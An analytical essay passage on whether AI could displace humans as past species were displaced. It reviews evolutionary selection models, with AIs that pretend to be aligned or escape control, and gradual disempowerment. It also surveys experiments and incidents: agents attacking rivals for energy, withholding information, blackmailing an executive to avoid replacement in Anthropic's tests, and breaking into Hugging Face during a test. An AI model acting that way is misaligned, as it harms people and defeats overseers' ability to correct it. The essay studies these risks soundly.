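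A large population does not guarantee its members good lives. A chicken bred for meat usually lives about six weeks, though chickens can live for years. Most bison are now ranch animals, and managers often capture or kill Yellowstone's wild bison when they leave the park. Coyotes are the most persecuted of these animals but have the most control over their own lives. They face traps and poison, but they find their own food and mates and have spread across a larger range than they had before people tried to eliminate them.

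### What the motive changes

Hostility can make people keep pursuing a species after it stops being profitable. In 1978, when smallpox seemed to be gone, WHO offered $1,000 for a report of a genuine new case. Someone hunting for profit would have given up long before, but WHO had good reason to spend more on each remaining case, because a single missed one could have started the disease spreading again. Hostility does not always last that long. Tasmania kept its thylacine bounty at a pound, then stopped paying it while thylacines were still alive.

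Motive doesn't reliably predict how quickly a species will disappear. Sailors who had nothing against the sea cow wiped it out within 27 years of finding it, while the thylacine survived for more than a century after a land company offered the first bounties in 1830. The pace depends partly on how many animals there are, how fast they breed and how easily people can reach them. For a given species, though, a determined campaign can be much faster than ordinary use. Smallpox was still spreading in 1967, 171 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination, but the intensified campaign that began that year ended its natural spread in ten years.

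How well a refuge protects a species also depends on people's motives. A remote cove can save seals from sealers who would lose money by going there, but not from someone determined to kill every seal. A valley may not protect a species from farmers who want the land and do not know what lives in it. People who care about a species can guard its refuge, provided they know where it is and can keep others out.

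The motive also affects which remedy might work. Sheep farmers may tolerate a predator if someone compensates them for lost lambs, and a quota can restrain hunters. Neither would have saved the locust if valley farming destroyed it, because the farmers were growing crops and needed a reason to leave some land alone. The North Atlantic right whale has had legal protection from whalers since the 1930s, yet only about 380 remain. Ships now hit them and fishing gear entangles them, so it is more useful to slow the ships and change the gear.

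These cases cannot show how often each motive leads to extinction, because most are famous for a dramatic outcome. The table shows only that, under most of the motives, some animals died out and others survived.

| People's attitude | Died out | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Falkland Islands wolf, thylacine; smallpox and rinderpest outside laboratories | Coyotes, rats |
| Indifference, with harm as a side effect | Rocky Mountain locust (probably) | North Atlantic right whale, so far |
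| Killing for use | Steller's sea cow, great auk, passenger pigeon | Antarctic fur seal |
| Concern | Aurochs | Mountain gorilla, humpback whale, American bison |
| Need for the living animal | None of the cases here | Cattle, and horses in smaller numbers |

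## Evolutionary models of AI populations

Cattle and horses multiplied because people needed them. If AI systems needed people, that might protect humans too. Some researchers use evolutionary theory to study this possibility and to work out which kinds of AI would spread. Their results depend on their assumptions, and nobody has observed AI populations evolving like this over many generations.

### How selection could act on AI systems

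Suppose a company has two versions of an AI model and its customers prefer one of them. The company runs more copies of that version, uses its popularity to raise money, and builds the next model from it. The other version disappears. This is selection, even though neither version wanted to reproduce.

AI systems can easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. They differ, because banks, armies and hospitals want different things from them. They pass on their characteristics, because developers reuse the parameters, training data and designs of earlier models and copy their rivals. And they spread at different rates, because users and investors favour some over others. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove from its computers, but users left it for better browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft then built its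 replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a rival's product, although browsers have no intentions.

Hendrycks's 2023 argument goes from these conditions to the loss of human control:

1. Companies and governments will run many AIs with different goals and restrictions.
2. Competition will push them to hand more decisions to the AIs that get the best results.
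3. AIs that gain influence, evade rules or are hard to switch off will often get better results or stay in use longer.
4. Developers will therefore copy and build on those AIs more than on others.
5. Over many generations, these traits will become common, even if nobody designed them.
6. Once such AIs no longer need people, they will have little reason to cooperate with them.

To illustrate the third step, Hendrycks imagines one firm that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and has options the first lacks. Similarly, a firm can easily drop an AI that does one small job, but not one built into all its daily operations. The built-in AI is therefore more likely to still be in use when developers choose what to copy.

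Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever goes on inside the system. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job would often count as selfish. His claim that selfishness needs no malice is therefore true by definition, but the claim that selfish behaviour will spread needs evidence.

Evolution sometimes favours helping others, and Hendrycks considers whether it might lead AIs to help people. Animals help relatives, but AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us. Animals also help those who can return the favour, as vampire bats do when they share blood with hungry members of their group. Hendrycks expects reciprocity to protect people only while they have something to offer AIs. The last step of his argument depends on AIs no longer needing people.

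As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he cites the shift from chess programs whose rules engineers could inspect to deep learning systems that even their makers do not fully understand. This shows that developers will give up a useful safety property for better performance, but not that the resulting systems became more selfish.

### Breeding or wild selection

Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves in a forest and dogs in a kennel, but selection produces very different animals in the two settings. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use this difference to answer Hendrycks. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, and this intense selection against selfishness produced obedient dogs.

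Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, Boudry and Friederich considered the AI systems of their time domesticated, because developers decided which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated animals and AIs can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

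An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to hide it, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But a trait doesn't have to originate through selection. A mutation arises by accident and can then spread if nothing removes it. If selfishness arose by accident in an AI's training, developers who could not detect it could not select against it. Boudry and Friederich add that, to count as Darwinian, the deception would have to build up over many generations without developers ever responding effectively, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

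Competition between developers is a harder test of the comparison with breeding. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer while companies and states competed to develop it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well.

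Aviation is a favourable example because the customers are themselves at risk in a crash. Customers have less reason to demand safety when someone else would suffer the harm, which is why factories polluted rivers until laws stopped them. Suppose careless AI systems do 1% of the work in an industry, and their share grows by 20% a year relative to that of careful ones. They would do half the work after about 25 years. A fine that cost careless firms more than they gained from carelessness would reverse the trend. Breeding AI systems under competition can therefore produce safe ones, but only if someone makes carelessness unprofitable.

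Breeders can also get traits they never wanted, even when they control reproduction throughout. Owners of show dogs competed to produce flatter faces, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe as a result.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off, but only if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Even then, they think very intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such planning would make the process less Darwinian, but not necessarily safer for people.

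### What a penalty selects for

People can select AI systems only for traits they can observe. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when those observations are unreliable. In the model, an AI system earns resources that go toward making more copies of it. An aligned system uses some of these resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed one uses them all to replicate itself.

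People penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, for instance by denying them computing power. In the worked example, alignment reduces a system's growth by 10%. A self-directed system can avoid the penalty by looking aligned, which reduces its growth by 15%, or by copying itself outside human control, which reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the remaining systems. The table gives the growth of each type as a share of what a self-directed system would achieve without penalties.

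| Growth that people take from systems judged self-directed | Openly self-directed | Aligned | Pretends to be aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Aligned systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty does not deter self-directed systems. A harsher one lets pretenders overtake aligned systems, because it does too much damage to those that evaluators misjudge. If evaluators made no mistakes, aligned systems would keep 90% of their growth under any penalty and always outgrow the pretenders. With these values, improving evaluation is therefore safer than increasing the penalty.

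The figures for how much pretence handicaps an agent are invented for illustration. As Lo and Zhao note, some AI agents have already tried to fool the software that graded them, but those incidents do not show how large the handicap is or whether pretence spreads over generations.

### Dependence as a form of insurance

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. Lo and Zhao find that dependence alone is not enough for selection to produce that result. If an AI makes people healthier or richer, they can support more AI systems of every kind, including those that did nothing for them. The helpful system alone bears the burden of helping, but its rivals share the benefit. Selection can favour alignment only if people give something extra to the systems that helped.

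In their model, people do this mainly by repairing AI systems. A lineage is a family of AI instances that share parameters and equipment, such as the many copies of one commercial model, so a single fault, power failure or shutdown can disable all of them at once. People then restore some instances and try to choose those that were aligned.

A generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year. Suppose that a shared failure happens in 2% of cycles, that alignment reduces an instance's growth by 10%, that people always recognise aligned instances, and that AI systems cannot repair themselves. A lineage with no aligned instances grows fastest at first, but dies out after the first shared failure because nobody restores it. A fully aligned lineage survives, but loses 10% of its growth in every normal cycle. The lineage that grows fastest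 in the long run is 20% aligned. It loses only 2% of its growth in a normal cycle, and people restore the aligned fifth after a failure.

If people offer repairs but no other reward, the aligned share that selection favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1),

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1.

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
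- *c* is the share of its growth that an aligned instance gives up.
- *s* is the accuracy of targeting, which has to be above one half. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it.

The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that a lineage can provide for itself. With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.10, the formula gives these shares:

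| Accuracy of targeting (*s*) | Self-repair relative to human repair (*h*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |

Two thresholds follow. If *s* is no higher than

((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*)/((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*),

which is about 0.855 here, selection favours no alignment even in AI systems that depend on people for every repair. And if *h* reaches

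*p*/((1 − *p*)*c*),

or about 0.20, selection favours no alignment even when people target their repairs perfectly. AI systems would not have to match human repair crews for alignment to disappear. In this example, a fifth of the crews' capacity would be enough, because failures are too rare to justify a high premium.

Rewards in normal cycles can make alignment much more advantageous. With targeting at 95%, selection favours full alignment if the instances that people choose to reward get a bonus worth about 11% of normal growth. People would have to direct these extra resources to systems that had benefited them. Ordinary sales would not count if self-directed systems earned just as much from them.

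Selection could also undermine the conditions that favour alignment. A lineage might develop its own capacity for repair, and once this gives more protection than alignment for the same resources, selection switches completely to self-repair. Even if no lineage does this, the AI population could grow until a fixed number of human repairers is spread too thinly to make a difference. People might also stop checking which systems deserve repair, since checking takes effort and those who never check still benefit when others do.

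### When dependence protects people

Selection can favour some alignment and still leave too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow by itself, that aligned AI activity adds to this growth, and that self-directed activity reduces it. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can increase without limit, people need an aligned share above

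harm/(benefit + harm),

where benefit and harm are the effects of equal amounts of aligned and self-directed activity. If the two are equally strong, at least half of AI activity has to be aligned. The 20% in the example falls far short.

AI systems' complete dependence on people can still protect people in this model. As human numbers fall, people can repair fewer AI systems, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. The smaller AI population does less harm, and the human population can recover. In one simulation, selection held the aligned share at 20%, below the 32% that people needed, and human numbers fell. The AI population then collapsed, people recovered, and the AI population began to grow again.

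This protection disappears if AI systems can repair themselves well enough to outgrow the human population without help. They keep spreading as people decline, and with fewer people to repair them, selection favours even less alignment. The outcome may then depend on chance differences in when failures occur. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only this timing. In 52% of them, people reached safety within ten human generations because their numbers and repair capacity grew before AI became too abundant. Early failures helped by slowing the AI population's growth.

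Gause's *Didinium* depended on its prey and still ate all of it, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that dependence protects a species. People survive in Lo and Zhao's model partly because its populations can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, so even a population of a thousandth of a person could recover. A real population of a few hundred could die out in one bad winter. Avoiding extinction is also compatible with most people dying.

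Dependence protects only what the stronger party needs. If AI systems needed ten thousand technicians, they would have a reason to keep that many alive. They might also keep them under control, as people do with cattle.

### The assumptions behind the results

Lo and Zhao call their account of human growth "reduced-form", meaning that they assume how AI activity affects the number of people rather than deriving it from food, wages or war. The human population would not decline in the model without the assumption that self-directed activity harms people. The results therefore show how such harm might continue or stop, but are not evidence that it would occur.

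The model also assumes that each instance in a lineage acts independently. If all of them acted alike, a lineage could not contain a few aligned instances as insurance, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. Most of the results assume that the AI population reaches the favoured share immediately. In simulations, the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years, to get close to that share after people stopped controlling which AIs spread. AI systems would probably change for many other reasons in that time.

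Nobody has good data for the important numbers, especially how often failures would destroy every instance that people did not restore. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI systems depended wholly on human repair. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. When people also gave a bonus of 20% in normal cycles, the figure rose to 36.4%. When Lo and Zhao instead made four of the ranges more favourable, it rose to 99.7%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, and the wide spread shows how much the results depend on the chosen values.

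### Gradual disempowerment

An obedient AI could also displace people, much as tractors displaced most horses on American farms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society in small steps, without overtly hostile AI or any single breakthrough. The process could begin, for example, when a ministry replaces clerks with AI to save money, or a company replaces managers because its competitors have.

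Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers. This lets people put pressure on institutions by threatening to strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, a government could ignore such threats more easily, and its policies could drift away from what people wanted without anyone attacking anyone.

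Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens, and some of these governments pay little attention to them. Norway is rich in oil and remains a strong democracy, but it had democratic institutions long before it found oil. The timing suggests that people would do better to secure their political rights before institutions stop depending on their work.

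People might also lose the ability to manage without AI. In a separate model, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who keep this ability have 30% fewer offspring, but that only they can reproduce when AI systems fail. If failures occur in 6% of human generations, selection favours a population in which 20% of people stay independent. If failures occur in only 1.5%, the share drops to 5%. More reliable AI thus leaves fewer people able to take back control. In reality, people would probably learn or abandon such skills much faster than selection could change how common they are.

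*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the gradual disempowerment argument and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because AI development relies on chip factories, power stations, investors and courts. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI gradually weakens political and economic systems and makes their collapse more likely, and a collapse could halt AI development too. The objection is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, since institutions could run efficiently and keep building better AI while doing less and less for people.

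Whether a government serves people also depends less on whether it needs them than the argument implies. Most retired people no longer work, yet many governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But votes have an effect only because officials, judges and police officers act on the results. If AI systems did those jobs, voters would have to rely on those systems to follow the law.

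## Experiments and incidents with present AI systems

Evolutionary models of AI rely on assumptions about how AI systems would treat others, but researchers have also observed how existing systems behave when they share a resource, run short of energy or meet an obstacle. In some of these cases, AI agents (systems that take a series of actions by themselves) harmed or disregarded others. The records provide some evidence about whether anything like hostility was involved.

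None of these cases shows one population displacing another. Most took place in simulations with a few agents, usually copies of the same model, and an agent that "died" lost nothing outside the simulation. The cases provide evidence about motive but very little about how likely displacement is.

### Sharing a limited resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested fifteen language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, the copies privately choose how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to the lake's limit. If each copy takes 10 tons, the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the 25 tons left grow only to 50, and a catch of 10 tons each would then empty the lake. Two other versions use a pasture and a polluted river.

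Most of the models never kept the resource going for the full twelve months. Even GPT-4o, the most successful, let it collapse in 7 of 15 runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of large catches. Agents did better when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Conversation between agents also reduced overuse by 21%. Miscalculation explains both results better than a wish to harm the other agents.

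In another test, a newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The group's shared resource survived in 33% of runs, compared with 53% without the newcomer. The difference is only three runs in fifteen and could easily be chance, but any extra harm came from an instruction to be indifferent rather than from malice.

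Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one of four agents more power than the rest. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three have taken. A "king" does the same but can take everything left. In the harshest version, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows, for six of the eleven models, how many of five runs ended with the resource collapsing.

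| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The scoring explains why an agent might overuse the pool without wishing anyone harm. Taking $3 adds 1 to an agent's score and lowers each agent's share of the remaining pool by 0.75. The taker therefore gains 0.25 in that round, while the other three lose 0.75 each. Over twelve rounds, restraint would lead to higher scores because the pool regrows.

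Poor arithmetic cannot explain all of these collapses. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left. The models were also not simply playing a greedy king. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for two of the models, the results barely changed.

### Whether the harm stops when there is enough

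If agents harm others only to get a resource, they should stop when the resource is plentiful. Several experiments varied the amount available, so they test motive better than a single run under scarcity can.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026), four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maintain its own service and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the whole group would have later. Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. All three models tested preserved the reserve when it could replenish up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, but when it could replenish at most 9.17, they ran it down to an average of 39% to 58% below the level at which it refills fastest. The study does not report the share of runs that collapsed.

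The agents could have avoided this by reducing their demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. They behaved like a planner who gives little weight to the future. In the study's calculations, self-interested users preserved the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, but depleted it at 90%. At those rates, service ten rounds ahead is worth about 60% and 35% as much as service now. The agents could not see what any other agent had taken earlier, so they had no basis for a grudge against a particular neighbour.

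Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in a fishery write and vote on laws, including laws to exile a member. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch falls to 28 units, enough for only four agents. A run succeeds if the group lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves, and exile does not count as starvation.

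When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups without laws succeeded, compared with 75% of groups with them, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the figures were 0% and 2.5%. Agents often proposed exile, but laws that would exile a named member passed only 1.6% of the time. In a controlled test, voters approved an exile law in 8% of cases when a preview named the member who would be removed, and in 55% when the removal would happen later. If hostility towards particular members were behind the votes for exile, knowing who would go would hardly make agents more reluctant.

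Rehm also gave some groups in the harshest version a treasury of 100 units. Proposals for exile almost disappeared, and 11 of 40 groups succeeded, ten of them with all five members still in the group. Agents that simply wanted a member gone would have had just as much reason to propose exile with a full treasury. Longer reasoning also raised success to 11 of 40 groups, but all 11 had removed at least one member.

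### Attacks and withheld help

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. Staying still used one unit per step, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt told agents that they could "attack and kill" others for their energy, or share their own. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials.

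One attacker told its victim that it had no choice because its energy was low, and added, "No hard feelings." Read literally, the message describes killing as a means of survival. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests as few as six trials per model, so the differences between models are uncertain. Even without extreme scarcity, in a larger simulation with food available, GPT-4o agents occasionally attacked, though they often shared.

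Withholding help is harder to explain without some form of hostility when an agent gains nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sending information, kept a copy of what they sent, and had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 79%.

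To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. It reached only 15% when software made the requests and the agents had to answer them. They call such behaviour sabotage and suggest that some models may have been competing with the others.

o3's private notes suggest a different reason. In more than a third of them, o3 described withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The agents wrote as if they were trading, although they had nothing to bargain for. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. A bonus that small should be enough to move an indifferent agent, though it might also outweigh a mild wish to stay ahead of the others.

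More reasoning does not reliably make agents more considerate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models built to reason before answering often failed to sustain cooperation in games where traditional models did better. The models were playing with other AI agents, and they might treat people differently.

### Blackmail in a test and a real intrusion

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested how models would behave in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model that handled a company's email read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan.

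*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's report. Models from every major developer tested showed some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. This included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have killed someone. Anthropic had set up the conflict and given the models the means to do harm. It knew of no such case in real use at the time. The experiments show that some models would do harm under those conditions, but not how often such conditions arise.

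Blackmail is intentional, but the blackmailer uses the threat to get something else. If the executive had cancelled the replacement, the model would have had no further use for the threat, whereas a malicious blackmailer might have exposed him anyway.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's earlier account, reported by The Decoder, was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Neither explanation for the break-in involves hostility towards Hugging Face.

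### Narrow training that produced hostile statements

Some AI systems have expressed hostility to people. Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly across many unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the experiments that made the effect widely known in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by saying that AIs should enslave humans.

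The training examples contained no such statements. The training did not have this broad effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model may have learned to imitate an assistant that would secretly deceive a user, not just to write bad code.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies from question to question. They could partly predict a model's answers after the narrow training from its internal activity on the same questions before the training. This suggests that the training draws on associations the model already has.

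Saying that humans should be enslaved is different from trying to enslave them. But developers can give a model access to email, money or computer code, and a model that produces hostile plans could then carry them out. AI could therefore act with hostility, although the other experiments suggest that it can cause harm without hostility.

### Why a model's words are weak evidence of motive

Language models learn from text in which people apologise before doing harm and fictional robots declare war on humanity. A model could be imitating such text when it says "No hard feelings" or when it calls for enslaving humans. Anyone who dismisses the hostile statement for this reason has the same reason to be cautious about the friendly one.

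Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Yadav and colleagues warn that this reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it, though they think the consistent patterns in their experiment are meaningful. In Borah's simulation, Llama-3.3-70B wrote about balancing extraction with conservation but sometimes took $60 from a pool that could hold at most $120.

Researchers may also fail to look for hostility. Borah had two people label 360 samples of the agents' reasoning as either prosocial or individualistic. The psychological theory behind these labels has a third category, competitive, which is the closest of the three to malice and describes those who try to widen the gap between their own payoff and everyone else's. Borah left it out because the agents were supposed to maximise their own payoffs, not the gap, so the study could not have counted hostile reasoning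 even if some agents had produced it.

The records themselves can be unreliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined after the Hugging Face intrusion were spoofed. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to study the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and working conditions produced them. Such a study would require more evidence than the model's own explanation.

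Small changes in wording can also change what a model does. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, but Gemini-2.5-Pro's stayed at 50%. They took GPT-4o's change as evidence that its original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The change fits equally well with a model that continues whatever kind of story the prompt begins. In Rehm's voting test, one sentence could raise support for an agent's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A motive inferred from a model's behavior under one prompt may therefore not explain its behavior under another.

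Researchers can learn more by changing what an agent stands to gain. They could let it achieve everything it was instructed to do, then offer it a chance to harm another agent by giving up something of its own. An agent that repeatedly accepted, under many different wordings, would resemble the shepherd who keeps killing wolves after his flock is safe. If it stopped once the harm was no longer useful, that would be better evidence against malice than any assurance it gave.

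## How far the record of species applies to AI

AI systems do not eat or breed, and people build them on purpose. Critics of the second species argument think differences like these make past extinctions a poor guide to what AI might do. Some of their objections would hold no matter how capable AI became, while others depend on people continuing to control what AI runs on.

### Intelligence, culture and numbers

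In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, mid-2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues deny that species form a ranking with the most intelligent at the top. They describe a web of interdependent species and expect natural selection to favour cooperation between species very often. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, chimpanzees do not control leopards either, and big cats sometimes kill them. Only humans control other species on a large scale, so the rule that the more intelligent species takes over rests on one case.

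Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that people became more powerful than chimpanzees because they had language and built on the inventions of earlier generations. He notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that a human brain achieves little in isolation. He calls both language and building on earlier inventions steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. AI might improve on human science but cannot be the first to have it, so he thinks AI will not have the same kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees.

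If shared knowledge and numbers made humans powerful, though, AI systems may come to have more of both. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* note that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI might copy itself in minutes. Language models also learn from far more text than anyone could read. And one side can overpower another without having an ability that the other lacks entirely. The Aztecs, like the Spaniards, had language, cities and technology built up over generations, but the Spaniards still took control of Mexico with the help of local allies and smallpox.

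Vinding also uses chess to argue that human ability covers much of the possible range. On the usual rating scale, a beginner is rated about 300, the best human ever reached 2,882, and a perfect player might reach about 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to the beginner. But a player who is 700 points behind still loses almost every game. The rating formula gives that player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or less than two points in a hundred games.

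Intelligence matters less in conflicts where both sides can get hurt. One commenter gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight can beat a more intelligent opponent, whose best response is to swerve. This strategy works only for a side that can do real damage. Chimpanzees cannot threaten people with it, but people could threaten an AI that needed their power stations.

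The objection therefore refutes a simple ranking of species by brainpower, but not an argument based on broader capability, including culture, technology and numbers.

### Competition, hunting and environmental change

Richards and colleagues list three ways one species drives another extinct: by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, and by changing the environment. They wrote that none of these applied to AI at the time.

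On competition, they argued that AI depends on people for its energy, materials, chips and maintenance, which is still largely true. But an animal can compete for a resource that people give it. The aurochs lost its grazing to cattle because people wanted beef and milk. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI is a major reason for their growth. In Ireland they used about a fifth of metered electricity in 2023, more than all the country's urban homes, though mostly for ordinary computing. By then the grid operator had stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin. AI competes with other uses of electricity, but people still decide who gets it and can refuse to supply AI.

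Richards and colleagues wrote that AI cannot physically hunt people and could kill large numbers of them only if someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. AI agents have since become more independent. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, an organisation outside their test, though nobody had asked them to. But breaking into computers is very different from hunting people, and those agents ran on machines that their developer could switch off.

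The essay described AI's carbon emissions as tiny compared with those of construction and transport. It left open whether AI would ever become a major source, since both its use and its efficiency were likely to grow. It also noted that people have to build data centres.

A description of AI in 2023 cannot refute an argument about AI that is more capable than people. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill people if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation. They expect automating this work to take a long time, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they see every major step towards it as a point at which people could intervene.

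A checkpoint helps only if people use it. In 1857, an Ohio legislative committee had a chance to protect the passenger pigeon but decided that the bird needed no protection. People have a much stronger reason to protect themselves than Ohio's legislators had to protect pigeons. However, the companies and governments that profit from each step towards automation may not be the ones it harms. An AI might also persuade people to take those steps on its behalf. Richards and colleagues answer that society should prepare by fighting existing manipulation and scams.

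They also expect a superintelligent AI to preserve people because it would depend on them, as people depend on plants for oxygen. But people have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age, and wiped out many plant species, without running short of oxygen. Dependence protects only as much of the weaker party as the stronger one needs, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

Richards and colleagues also object to making extinction from AI a global priority. They compare the case for it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any probability, however small. They support some research on extinction but would rather focus limited attention on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. The comparison is fair only if extinction is very unlikely, and their argument that it is relies mainly on AI's dependence and on the checkpoints. Someone who puts the probability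 at 5% can take the danger seriously without assuming an infinite penalty.

### The influence of AI's makers

AI developers create their systems and can choose what those systems learn and discard the ones that turn out badly, which is why Boudry and Friederich compared developers to dog breeders. Chimpanzees had no such control over humans, which limits the analogy in Carlsmith's remark, quoted by AI Impacts: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

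In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett explains how such control might last. Judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to spot bad behaviour in an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves and adjust its rewards accordingly. That AI could then help them train the next one, and so on. Barnett took the ease of aligning GPT-4, released in 2023, as significant evidence for this plan.

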